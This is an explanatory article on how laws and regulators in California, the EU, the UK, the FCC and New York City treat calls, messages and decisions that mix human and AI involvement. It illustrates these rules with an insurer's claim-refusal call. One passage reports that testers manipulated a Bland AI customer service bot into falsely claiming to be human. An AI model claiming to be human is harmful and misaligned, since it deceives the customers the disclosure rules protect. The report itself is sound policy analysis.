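# How to describe mixed human and AI involvement in calls, messages and decisions

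## What mixed human and AI involvement looks like

Mixed human and AI involvement occurs when a person and an AI system each supply part of a call, message or decision. A call-centre worker may read out sentences that a language model wrote a second earlier, or a synthetic voice may run the conversation while an employee follows it on a screen. Most disclosure rules depend on whether the other party is a human or a machine, and neither label quite fits these cases. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about what should replace that distinction, and about who should be held responsible when a mixed call or decision goes wrong.

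For example, an insurer might refuse a customer's claim and then phone the customer to explain the refusal and how to appeal. There are at least five ways to run this call, with different mixes of human and AI involvement.

- Version A: an employee talks in their own words while AI software takes notes.
- Version B: an employee reads out sentences that an AI system suggests on a screen as the conversation moves.
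- Version C: an employee chooses the words, but the customer hears them in a synthetic voice, or in the employee's own voice with a different accent.
- Version D: an AI system talks. One employee watches twelve such calls at once and can step into any of them.
- Version E: an AI system talks alone, about a refusal that a model proposed and a person approved.

In versions A to D, a human claims handler decided to refuse the claim, while in version E the refusal started with a model. The customer is the recipient, the person who gets the call, message or decision. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system and on whose behalf its staff act. The operator is the employee who works with the AI system or supervises it during the call. Version E has no operator. Somebody approved the refusal before the call, but that person may never hear the call itself.

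These versions differ in who did which part of the work, but the recipient cannot hear that, and several of them sound alike. In both A and B, the recipient hears a human voice talking about a claim, and good accent software makes C hard to tell from either. D sounds like E until the operator steps in.

### AI-mediated communication

Researchers were already calling part of this "AI-mediated communication" before chatbots were common. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined it as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach a communicative or interpersonal goal. Many of their examples now look modest, such as spelling correction or Gmail's smart replies, which are short ready-made answers the user can pick from. *AI-Mediated Communication Can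 Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) still relies on this definition, and treats language models as an extension of smart replies to longer messages that take account of the conversation so far.

The definition has limits that matter for the insurer's call. Hancock and colleagues left out assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because these represent no other individual, and also the ranking software behind a social media feed. They included a bot that a political candidate uses to talk to many voters. Versions B and C clearly fit the definition, and Naaman's lecture slides on the topic list both text suggestions and filters that shift a speaker's accent. Version A barely qualifies, since the notes change nothing the customer hears. Version E is hard to classify because the AI system speaks for a company, and it is unclear whether that makes it more like the candidate's bot or more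 like Siri. The refusal is also a decision, and the definition is about messages. Mixed involvement is the wider term because it covers decisions and AI systems that speak for an organisation.

Hancock and colleagues also proposed several dimensions along which such systems differ, of which magnitude and autonomy are the most relevant here. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, from correcting a spelling to writing a whole new text. Autonomy is how far the AI can act on messages without the sender's supervision. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) explains that magnitude depends mainly on what the system can technically do, while autonomy depends on how much control the design leaves to the user.

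Either of the two can easily be high while the other is low. In version B, the AI system may write every sentence of the call, which is the maximum magnitude, but the operator can ignore any of them. Accent software doesn't change any words, but it works in real time, so the operator cannot approve each sound before the customer hears it. A personal agent that writes and sends email from its user's account is high on both if the user never looks at the drafts. The recipient sees the user's name and address, just as with a message the user typed.

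### How common the middle versions are

Some of the best-documented cases come from insurance. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reports that Allstate, a large American insurer, built a writing tool for its claims staff, tried it on 50 employees and then extended it to all 14,000 who investigate claims. The tool removes jargon from the roughly 50,000 messages sent to customers each day and makes the language more empathetic. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* describes a larger role for AI, which writes most of these messages, while claims agents review them for accuracy. This is version B in written form, except that the employee sends the text instead of reading it aloud over the phone.

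Reports differ on how many staff are involved. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) gave 15,000 customer service agents, and InvestmentNews gave 23,000 representatives, so they may be counting different groups. On either count, each person sends an average of two to four messages a day. If the work is spread at all evenly, Allstate's staff should have time to read what they send, though they may not read it critically.

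The equivalent for phone calls is agent-assist software, which follows a live call and shows the operator prompts. Allstate was piloting one such tool with 30 employees in January 2025 and planned to give it to 20,000. If a customer mentions that the basement has flooded a few times and the operator doesn't follow up, the tool reminds the operator to ask about flood protection. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Quiq launches Voice Assist for live customer calls* that the software company Quiq released another such tool in September 2026, which updates its guidance to human agents during the conversation.

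Figures for the whole industry depend heavily on the survey question. The research firm ContactBabel found that use of agent-assist software rose from 14% to 21% in a year. *Industry Poll Reveals Confidence Gap as AI Agent Assist Adoption Accelerates* reports this alongside a webinar poll in which 30% of 46 respondents already used it. Salesforce, which sells such software, found in its *State of Service* survey from March and April 2026 that 85% of service organisations use AI in at least one form. The share using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves, rose from 39% to 66% in a year. These figures can all be true, but they count organisations, so one that tries a tool on 30 people counts the same as one that uses it on every call.

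In UnitedHealth Group's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results Teleconference Prepared Remarks* (2026), the head of the company's insurance business told investors that over 80% of calls from members use AI tools to help answer their questions. This figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI involvement. It would include calls where an employee searches a policy document with AI and then explains it in their own words, as well as calls where an employee reads an AI system's answer off the screen.

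UnitedHealth also uses version C. Sanas, which sells software that alters accents during live calls, named UnitedHealth as a customer in *We're at CCW this week. Come say hello and see what’s new* (2026). By Sanas' own figures, the software saved more than $2 million and reduced complaints about unclear speech by 70%. CX Today's *Can You Understand Me Now?* explains that the software shifts accent and pronunciation depending on the listener. Sanas presents it as a way of keeping the human agent at the centre of the call. A company could also combine it with agent-assist software, and the customer would then hear a person speaking one AI system's words in a voice altered by another.

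Version D is newer on the market. Sanas (2026) announced a product called Supervised AI in October 2026 and promised "a Human at the Helm of Every AI Customer Conversation" in the headline. Foroudian (2026) says in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* that one supervisor can watch up to four AI-led calls, with alerts when a call needs attention. The supervisor can listen in, take over the conversation and later hand it back, or privately guide the AI while it keeps talking. Private guidance reverses the roles in version B, since the AI speaks and a person makes suggestions.

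Exotel's *Human in the Loop, Not Out of the Loop* describes a higher ratio, with one person overseeing dozens of AI conversations and stepping in only when a traffic-light signal turns orange or red. Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* and Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describe similar arrangements without giving a number. Twelve calls per operator is therefore well within what vendors offer. An operator who divided an hour evenly among twelve simultaneous calls would give each one five minutes, compared with fifteen minutes for four calls. Alerts are meant to make that division less even, so the quality of oversight depends a good deal on whether they go off at the right moment.

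Evidence for version E is thinner. Allstate's chief information officer told Kell in January 2025 that the company was being cautious, but would at some point be comfortable "letting AI actually have the conversation" with the human in the background. For decisions, PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* quotes the head of UnitedHealthcare as saying that the company now automates very complex claims it had never expected to automate. In that remark, the executive does not distinguish between claims that are paid and claims that are refused.

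### Three purposes of disclosure

Sometimes there is no reason to tell the recipient anything. Hancock and colleagues thought it absurd to require disclosure that software had corrected a message's spelling. When disclosure is useful, it can serve any of three purposes, which are easy to confuse because a single sentence at the start of a call often has to serve them all.

One purpose of disclosure is to prevent deception. A customer who thinks they are talking to a person may be more patient or confide more than they would with a machine, and may resent finding out afterwards. In 2018, critics called Google Duplex deceptive because the assistant phoned to book an appointment in a lifelike voice without identifying itself as an AI.

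Disclosure can also help the recipient judge how far to rely on what they hear. Hancock and colleagues give the example of the notice that often accompanies a machine translation, which lets a reader attribute an odd phrase to the software rather than to the writer's intent. If the insurer's customer asks how long they have to appeal, the answer might come from an employee who knows the file or from a model that generated it while the customer was still speaking. Knowing which would help the customer, although the model's answer is not necessarily worse. It may come with a citation, unlike an answer from an employee's memory. Foroudian reports that every AI recommendation in the Sanas product cites its source document.

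The remaining purpose is to show who answers for what the recipient was told. If the deadline was wrong and the customer missed it, they need to know who is accountable. Mentioning AI can make this less clear. Hancock and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which people held task-oriented conversations by text. When a conversation failed, participants assigned their partner significantly less responsibility if smart replies had been in use. In older work on spelling errors, however, readers still blamed the writer rather than the spellchecker. So mentioning a tool sometimes shifts blame away from the person who used it, but it is hard to predict when. People who blame the operator less also don't necessarily blame the deployer instead.

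If the insurer's call is labeled only "AI", the label prevents deception well enough in version E, because the customer knows that no person is talking. But the customer doesn't learn whether anybody examined the refusal, or which person or office to complain to. In version C the same label is accurate about the voice but misleading about the content, and the customer may discount an explanation that a knowledgeable employee chose word by word. Labeling could also affect speakers, as Hancock and colleagues note a concern among legal scholars that broad disclosure laws could overburden people who depend on text-to-speech software.

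The label "human" has the opposite problem in version B. It correctly describes the voice, so the customer isn't misled about whether a person is there. But the customer may well assume the answer comes from the employee's own knowledge, and rely on it accordingly. They may also hold the employee to sentences the employee did not compose. If the insurer promised to stand behind everything said on the call, that would settle who is responsible for it, but a customer in version D would still believe that the friendly voice belongs to a person.

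Adding detail to a disclosure solves this problem only if the detail is relevant. Hancock and colleagues ask whether recipients should be told what a system is designed to achieve, as well as that it is in use. Allstate's writing tool, for example, is designed to sound empathetic. A customer whose claim was refused might read a warm message as a sign that the employee sympathises and would support an appeal. Knowing that AI wrote the message would help the customer a little, but it would help more to know that the company had set the tool to sound warm.

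### Ways of describing a mixed case

Disclosures come in three forms. A yes/no label has two values, AI or not AI, so somebody has to decide which applies to version B. A graded scale has several ordered levels, from no AI to full AI. Whoever draws it up must decide whether version B, a machine's words in a human voice, involves more AI than version C, a human's words in a machine's voice. A task description states who did each part, without combining the parts into one level. For version B it might read "wording by an AI system, voice and checking by the employee, decision by a claims handler."

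There are five positions on how to treat mixed cases, and some of them are compatible. Supporters of a single yes/no label want recipients to get a plain answer to whether they are dealing with AI. Supporters of a human review exemption would release the deployer from disclosure, or from some other duty, once a person has reviewed what the AI system produced. Others prefer a graded scale, so that light assistance and full automation carry different labels. Advocates of task description would have the deployer state who supplied the wording, the voice, the decision and the checking. Some would make the deployer liable for the call or decision whatever the label, so an insurer would be as liable for a wrong appeal deadline in version A as in version E.

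## The case for a single yes/no label

Most disclosure laws use a yes/no label. Its supporters can concede that it loses information in mixed cases and still argue that recipients understand it at once, companies can comply cheaply, and nobody has to dispute how much of a call was AI.

A customer who answers the insurer's call has a few seconds to take in a disclosure before the conversation moves on. "You are speaking to an AI system" fits in that time. Explaining who wrote the words, who voiced them and who checked them takes longer, and a customer worried about a claim may not follow it.

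The label also covers something many customers care about, which is whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Legislative staff collected surveys on this while California was considering AB 1609, a customer service chatbot bill that the governor signed on 28 September 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites an Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. People with this preference can act on a yes/no answer by asking for a person or hanging up. Both surveys date from 2024, when chatbots were much worse,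 so the preference may be weaker now.

A yes/no label is easy to comply with because the company doesn't need to work out what the AI contributed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of an earlier bill, AB 410, points out that a bot can identify itself in its first message, before the user has typed anything, or a banner above the chat box can identify it. Making the bot keep to that answer is harder. The committee mentions a customer service bot from Bland AI that had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily manipulated it into claiming to be human. Companies have to test for this, but they would have to do the same with a more detailed disclosure.

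A yes/no label is also easy to enforce. A prosecutor can phone the company and listen, and the company can't defend itself by saying that AI did only 40% of the work. The committee quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who warned that boundaries based on the level of human involvement lead to "highly fact-specific inquiries and murky line-drawing". They were discussing when the US Constitution protects AI output as speech, but a regulator who had to decide how much of version B is AI would face much the same problem.

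Lawmakers also have a constitutional reason to keep the label short. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that making all chatbots disclose themselves would violate the First Amendment. The committee called this debatable, because courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and routinely uphold them. It was most confident about requiring disclosure from bots that operate without human oversight, since their output has the weakest connection to any person's speech. Lawmakers who accept this reasoning have a motive to label full automation but not mixed cases.

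### How the rules define AI involvement

Under California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, an automated online account is a bot if software rather than a person produces "all or substantially all" of its posts and other activity. The law prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content and so sell something or influence a vote. A user who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

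This law doesn't cover the insurer's phone call in any of the five versions, because the call involves neither an online account nor a sale. The definition matters more if the insurer sells policies through a chat window. If an employee sends messages that a model drafted, as in a written version B, the account is probably not a bot, because a person decides to send each one. In a chat equivalent of version D, whether the account is a bot depends on how often the supervisor steps in. If the AI posts 850 out of 1,000 messages and supervisors type the other 150, a court would have to decide whether 85% is "substantially all". The law gives no figure, so it doesn't entirely avoid arguments about degree.

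As introduced in 2025, AB 410 would have gone further by extending the definition to accounts whose posts "are the result of generative artificial intelligence", which plausibly includes a message that a model wrote and an employee sent. The bill's author then agreed to limit the duty to people who use a bot to communicate autonomously. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this change exempted bots with "some form of human oversight", in line with an existing exemption for patient messages that a health professional has read. On that reading, a supervisor watching twelve chats might be enough to exempt version D from the label. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, so it never became law.

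Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name, must design them so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

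The article has no threshold like "substantially all", so the meaning of direct interaction matters more. In version B, the software interacts with the employee, who knows what it is, and the customer interacts with the employee. In version D, the AI system talks to the customer directly, and a supervisor on the line doesn't change that. Version C is less clear, because the customer hears the software's output but the software only relays what a person says. The duty also falls on the provider, so an insurer that buys a finished voice agent from a vendor may not owe it.

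AB 1609 is the most relevant of these laws to the insurer's call. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, but has no exemption for insurers. Businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. The June version used "would be misled", so the final wording is slightly stricter. Unlike the 2018 law, AB 1609 applies whether or not the business intends to deceive anyone.

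A customer can also ask for a human. The business must then make a good faith effort to connect them to a customer service agent within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. The law defines an agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support as the company's employee, contractor or representative. The definition doesn't cover where the agent's words come from.

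Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If each call counts, an insurer that makes 1,000 calls without the required disclosure could owe up to $9,995,000. If the whole campaign counts as one violation, the insurer could owe up to $5,000. Business groups wanted the law to rule out counting by call, but the final text leaves this open.

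The California Chamber of Commerce set out their objections in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a coalition that included several insurers' associations. The coalition argued that deadlines would push agents to favour speed over care and make it harder to deal with urgent calls first. It also wanted lower penalties, a chance to fix a first violation, and permission for AI to try to solve a problem before the company had to supply a person. Lawmakers accepted some of the coalition's smaller requests, such as using the account address to decide who lives in California and listing power shutoffs and telecom outages as valid excuses.

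The coalition did not ask lawmakers to drop the duty to disclose, even though its letter covers details as minor as a definition that no longer served a purpose. This is some evidence that a yes/no label costs businesses little. But the coalition had more expensive provisions to fight, so its silence doesn't show that businesses would accept any label.

New York City published its own proposal on 20 October 2026. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that companies would have to tell consumers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to companies doing business in the city whenever technology makes all or "substantially all" of the communication. Fines would start at $525 and rise to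 $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

The proposal covers old phone menus as well as AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, observes that the proposal defines an automated system by who is doing the talking. This definition is simpler than a definition of AI and won't go out of date as the technology changes. A company also can't avoid the label by calling its software something else.

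Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarises the proposal as requiring businesses to connect people quickly to a human agent when a chatbot can't fulfil their request. Brinsa describes a more flexible rule, in which the city would presume that a business with no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the business could rebut this. Customers would be able to join the queue for a human in a single step, such as pressing 0, and if nobody was available the business could offer an alternative such as a callback.

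### Phone calls and altered voices

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, proposed a rule specifically for AI calls in August 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) defines an "AI-generated call" as one that uses technology such as a language model to generate an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text, "to communicate with a called party over an outbound telephone call". Companies using an AI-generated voice would have to disclose it at the start of each call. The definition would cover the insurer's call to the customer, but not a call from the customer to the insurer.

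If the insurer used version B, a language model would produce a text and an employee would communicate it to the customer on an outbound call. Under a literal reading of the FCC's definition, that could be an AI-generated call. The FCC probably had text messages in mind, because it described the definition as covering "voice or text calls" and wanted to exclude AI that consumers never interact with. In any case, the disclosure at the start of a call would apply only to an AI-generated voice, and the customer in version B would hear a human voice.

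In version C, the FCC's proposal would often give a different result from the other rules. If the employee types and a synthetic voice speaks, the insurer would have to disclose an AI-generated voice, even though a person chose every word. The FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such a voice to make calls, if the calls contain no advertising. This partly addresses the concern about people who depend on text-to-speech software.

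Accent conversion is harder to classify. The FCC had already decided that voice cloning can count as an "artificial" voice under existing law. But in accent conversion a person is speaking live, and the customer hears an altered version of their voice. The software arguably produces voice content with machine learning, as the proposed definition requires. If that makes the call AI-generated, the insurer would have to give the same disclosure as it would for a call in which software generates the answers.

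The 2024 proposal appears to have stalled after the comment period closed that October. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring*, a March 2026 proposal about foreign call centres, mentions AI disclosure as something a pending Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require. The bill would also let customers ask for a transfer to a human in the United States.

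The FCC's questions about service quality, consumer choice and transparency cover where the human agent is and how well that person communicates in American English, but not AI agents or accent conversion. The commission proposes that phone and cable companies tell customers when a foreign call centre is handling their call, and that staff there be proficient in "American Standard English". It cites regional pronunciation as one reason customers struggle to understand agents, which is the problem accent software is meant to solve. A company could use this software on the line of an agent in the Philippines and tell the customer which country the call came from, but the customer would not know that software had changed the agent's voice.

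The FCC's draft wording for this disclosure also weakens the argument that a yes/no label is needed for brevity. The wording names the country, explains the right to a transfer and asks whether the customer wants one, all in about 36 words, or roughly 15 seconds read aloud. If regulators think this is workable at the start of a call, a short description of who did what may be too. Customers might still find "AI" easier to remember than a list of tasks.

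### The five versions compared

The table shows whether each rule would treat the call as AI, assuming the rule's other conditions are met. For the 2018 law, for example, this means the insurer is selling something in an online chat and intends to mislead. For AB 1609, it means the insurer is large enough and the bot could pass for a person.

| Version | 2018 bot law | EU Article 50(1) | AB 1609 | New York City proposal | FCC 2024 proposal |
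|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: employee talks, AI takes notes | No | No | No | No | No |
| B: employee reads out AI's sentences | Probably not | No | No | No | Perhaps in the definition, but no disclosure at the start |
| C: employee's words, synthetic or altered voice | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Yes if synthetic, unclear for accents |
| D: AI talks, employee watches twelve calls | Yes, unless supervisors step in a lot | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless supervisors do much of the talking | Yes |
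| E: AI talks alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules agree about versions A and E, and nearly agree about D. An insurer with one supervisor for every four calls gets the same label as an insurer with no supervisors. Supporters of a yes/no label can reasonably count this as an advantage, though it may seem unfair to the first insurer. If a supervisor were enough to remove the label, companies could hire one person to watch a hundred calls and present them all as human.

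Version D also has a practical problem that none of these rules clearly resolves. The AI system might start the call, hand it to the supervisor, and take over again a minute later. A disclosure at the start would be accurate except while the supervisor is speaking. If the AI's voice is similar to the supervisor's, the customer may not notice that the supervisor has left. The company could announce every change of speaker. That would still be a yes/no label, but the customer would hear it several times.

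In version E, the customer would hear the same disclosure if a claims handler rather than a model had proposed the refusal. A separate yes/no label for decisions could fix this without a scale. The insurer would then have to give two labels, which is already close to a description by task.

### Whether reading from a script should count

None of the five rules clearly requires disclosure in Version B, even if the model wrote every sentence the customer hears. Under AB 1609, Version B also counts as the human alternative to a chatbot. A customer who distrusts the insurer's bot can ask for a person, wait 15 minutes, and reach an employee who reads out answers from the same model. The business coalition had asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one who could resolve the problem. The final text doesn't require the agent to have any particular skill or authority.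 Brinsa makes a related point about the New York proposal, that customers are still stuck if the representatives they reach can't fix anything.

AB 1609 might make version B more common. A company that must supply a person within 15 minutes needs more staff at busy times, and AI prompts make it easier to use people with little training. Those employees would have less reason to depart from the prompts while other customers are waiting. This is a guess about how companies will respond, since the law hasn't taken effect.

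Defenders of the yes/no label can reply that it is about who is there, not who wrote the words. Call-centre employees read from scripts long before language models, and customers didn't expect to hear who had written them. An employee who reads out a bad suggestion can still notice that the customer is upset, realise that the answer doesn't fit, and say something else. The customer can ask for the employee's name. Version B is also an expensive way to avoid an AI label, because the company has to pay a person for every hour of it.

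Extending the label to AI help with wording would also make it less useful. If every call with any AI assistance were labeled "AI", most of UnitedHealth's calls from members would be, and the label would no longer help a customer tell an employee from a machine.

This reply works well if the label is meant to prevent deception about whether a person is there, but less well for a customer who wants to know how far to rely on an answer. The FCC quotes a complaint from a customer of the internet provider Brightspeed, who described its agents as "just people in a foreign call center reading from a script" and no real help. This is one complaint, which the agency selected to support its proposal, but talking to a person clearly didn't satisfy this customer. An AI label wouldn't have helped either, as nothing in the complaint suggests that AI wrote the script.

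The reply also assumes that the employee can depart from the script. If the insurer scores employees on how closely they follow the prompts, and disciplines those who don't, the employee contributes little more than a voice. None of the five rules distinguishes this employee from one who uses the prompts as a reminder and ignores half of them. Lawmakers could keep two labels and reserve "human" for calls where the employee can change what the customer hears. A prosecutor would then need to know how much freedom the employee had, which is much harder to learn by phoning the company and listening.

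## The case for exempting what a person has reviewed

Supporters of a human review exemption also care whether an employee is free to change what the customer hears. They argue that the duty to disclose AI should end once an accountable person has checked the system's output, because by approving a message that person adopts it as their own. Similarly, a manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant is responsible for its contents, and nobody expects the letter to mention the assistant.

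An exemption also gives companies a reason to check the messages a model drafts, because the insurer could leave the AI label off any message its staff had read. If every drafted message had to carry the label, reading them first would take staff time without removing it. Checking short messages needn't take long, since Allstate's claims staff each send only a few per day on average.

Supporters can also argue that labeling a message a qualified person has checked may mislead the recipient into discounting a correct answer. This argument is strongest if disclosure is meant to show who is accountable, and weaker for a recipient who wants to know who wrote the words. Some readers want disclosure even after a person has reviewed the text.

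### Messages that a person has read

California's *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024) contains a very simple version of the exemption. The law applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or verbal messages about a patient's clinical information. These messages must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and clear instructions for contacting a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

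Lawmakers added the exception while the bill was going through the legislature. The Medical Board of California (2024) described it as an exemption for written communications. A live AI call could hardly qualify anyway, because nobody can review a sentence before the model produces it. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) notes that the law doesn't cover messages about billing or appointments.

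AB 3030 sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read. A doctor who skims an AI-drafted message about a blood test for five seconds has arguably read and reviewed it. The exception also removes the requirement to include contact instructions, not just the disclaimer. That makes sense if the message comes from a named doctor whom the patient can ring, but the law doesn't require that.

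AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, leaves the exception unchanged and adds a separate duty. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI system's output informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence. The duty doesn't cover communication involving no professional judgement, such as reminders. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

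An earlier draft was stricter. The April version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output, and that professionals actually exercised independent judgement when they approved one. The final law protects only their ability to do so. A doctor who is free to disagree with the system but never thinks about its output would have been a problem under the April draft but may not be under the final law.

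Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required companies and public bodies to label published text that informs the public on matters of public interest if they used AI to generate or manipulate it. They can leave off the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe review in much more detail than AB 3030 does. Reviewers must deliberately examine the substance of the text, using relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, nor is approving the text without engaging with its substance. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.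 Readers should be able to find that party's identity and contact details easily, so they can still tell who to complain to when the text has no AI label.

If an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. This follows from the adoption argument, since people can only adopt what they have seen. An editor who approves an article and then has a model rewrite it in a warmer tone would need to review it again.

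The insurer's refusal letter is private correspondence, which the guidelines don't count as published, so Article 50(4) wouldn't apply to it. But the guidelines recognise a similar exemption under Article 50(1), the rule on AI systems that interact directly with people. Where a service blends AI and human replies, the AI replies need disclosure unless the people who are the customer's main contacts have "properly reviewed and sent" them. Allstate's staff review messages that AI wrote, which would probably qualify if the review is real. Having a supervisor watch twelve AI calls would not be enough, because the Commission warns against using the possibility of human intervention to avoid disclosure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

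### Decisions that a person has approved

The equivalent exemption for decisions is older and lifts more than a duty to disclose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* quotes the article, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but the person must then have safeguards, such as a way to get a human to intervene.

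Regulators decided early on that one click by an employee was not enough to take a decision outside the article, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own guidance and that of its EU counterparts, which required reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and to have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) highlights a further warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

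In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score for how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

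The judgment makes it harder to rely on a reviewer at the end of a chain. If the insurer in version E buys its refusal model from another company, the model's output may already count as the decision, even though a claims handler approves each refusal. The court gave no figure for "strongly". A handler who accepts 99 out of 100 proposed refusals may be deferring to the model, or may have read every file and found that the model was usually right.

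Article 22 still restricts such decisions in the EU. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the rule to an €825 million fine against Uber. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but keeping the word "solely".

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

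The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. They must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. People who designed the system or entered the data don't count as reviewers, because they have no influence over what it then decides. The company should also record how the person was involved.

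In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets a customer's credit limit and an employee looks at the case only if the customer objects. The ICO doesn't count this as meaningful human involvement, because the decision has already taken effect by the time the employee sees it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's public-sector technology office, similarly separates two legal roles for human review. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can be something a company owes people after an automated decision. An insurer can't offer a customer a human appeal and then use that appeal to argue that a person made the original decision.

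The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft, and the regulator called it forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

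The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The agency removed references to AI to make the rules simpler to implement, so a company can't avoid them by arguing that its software isn't AI.

Under the definition of human involvement that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Clearwater, in *CCPA's New Era*, calls this a high bar. If a review meets it, the business doesn't owe the consumer the notices and rights that come with automated decisions.

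Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* gives 1 January 2026 as the date the regulations were due to take effect, but businesses that already automate significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The rules may not help the insurer's customer, because Clearwater's examples of covered decisions include lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance. The rules probably don't cover a refusal to pay for flood damage, though a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment might count as a healthcare decision.

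### Applying the tests to version E

The tests require different things of a reviewer. For the GDPR, the table combines the article with regulators' guidance because the article itself mentions only "solely" automated decisions.

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What they must examine | What they must be able to change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Enough to hold a healthcare licence or certificate | The message | Nothing specified | In force |
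| EU Article 50(4) | The subject of the text | The substance, including the facts | The text, if the company relies on editorial control | In force, with non-binding guidelines |
| GDPR Article 22 | Enough to disagree with the system | The recommendation and other relevant factors | The decision | In force, as interpreted in SCHUFA |
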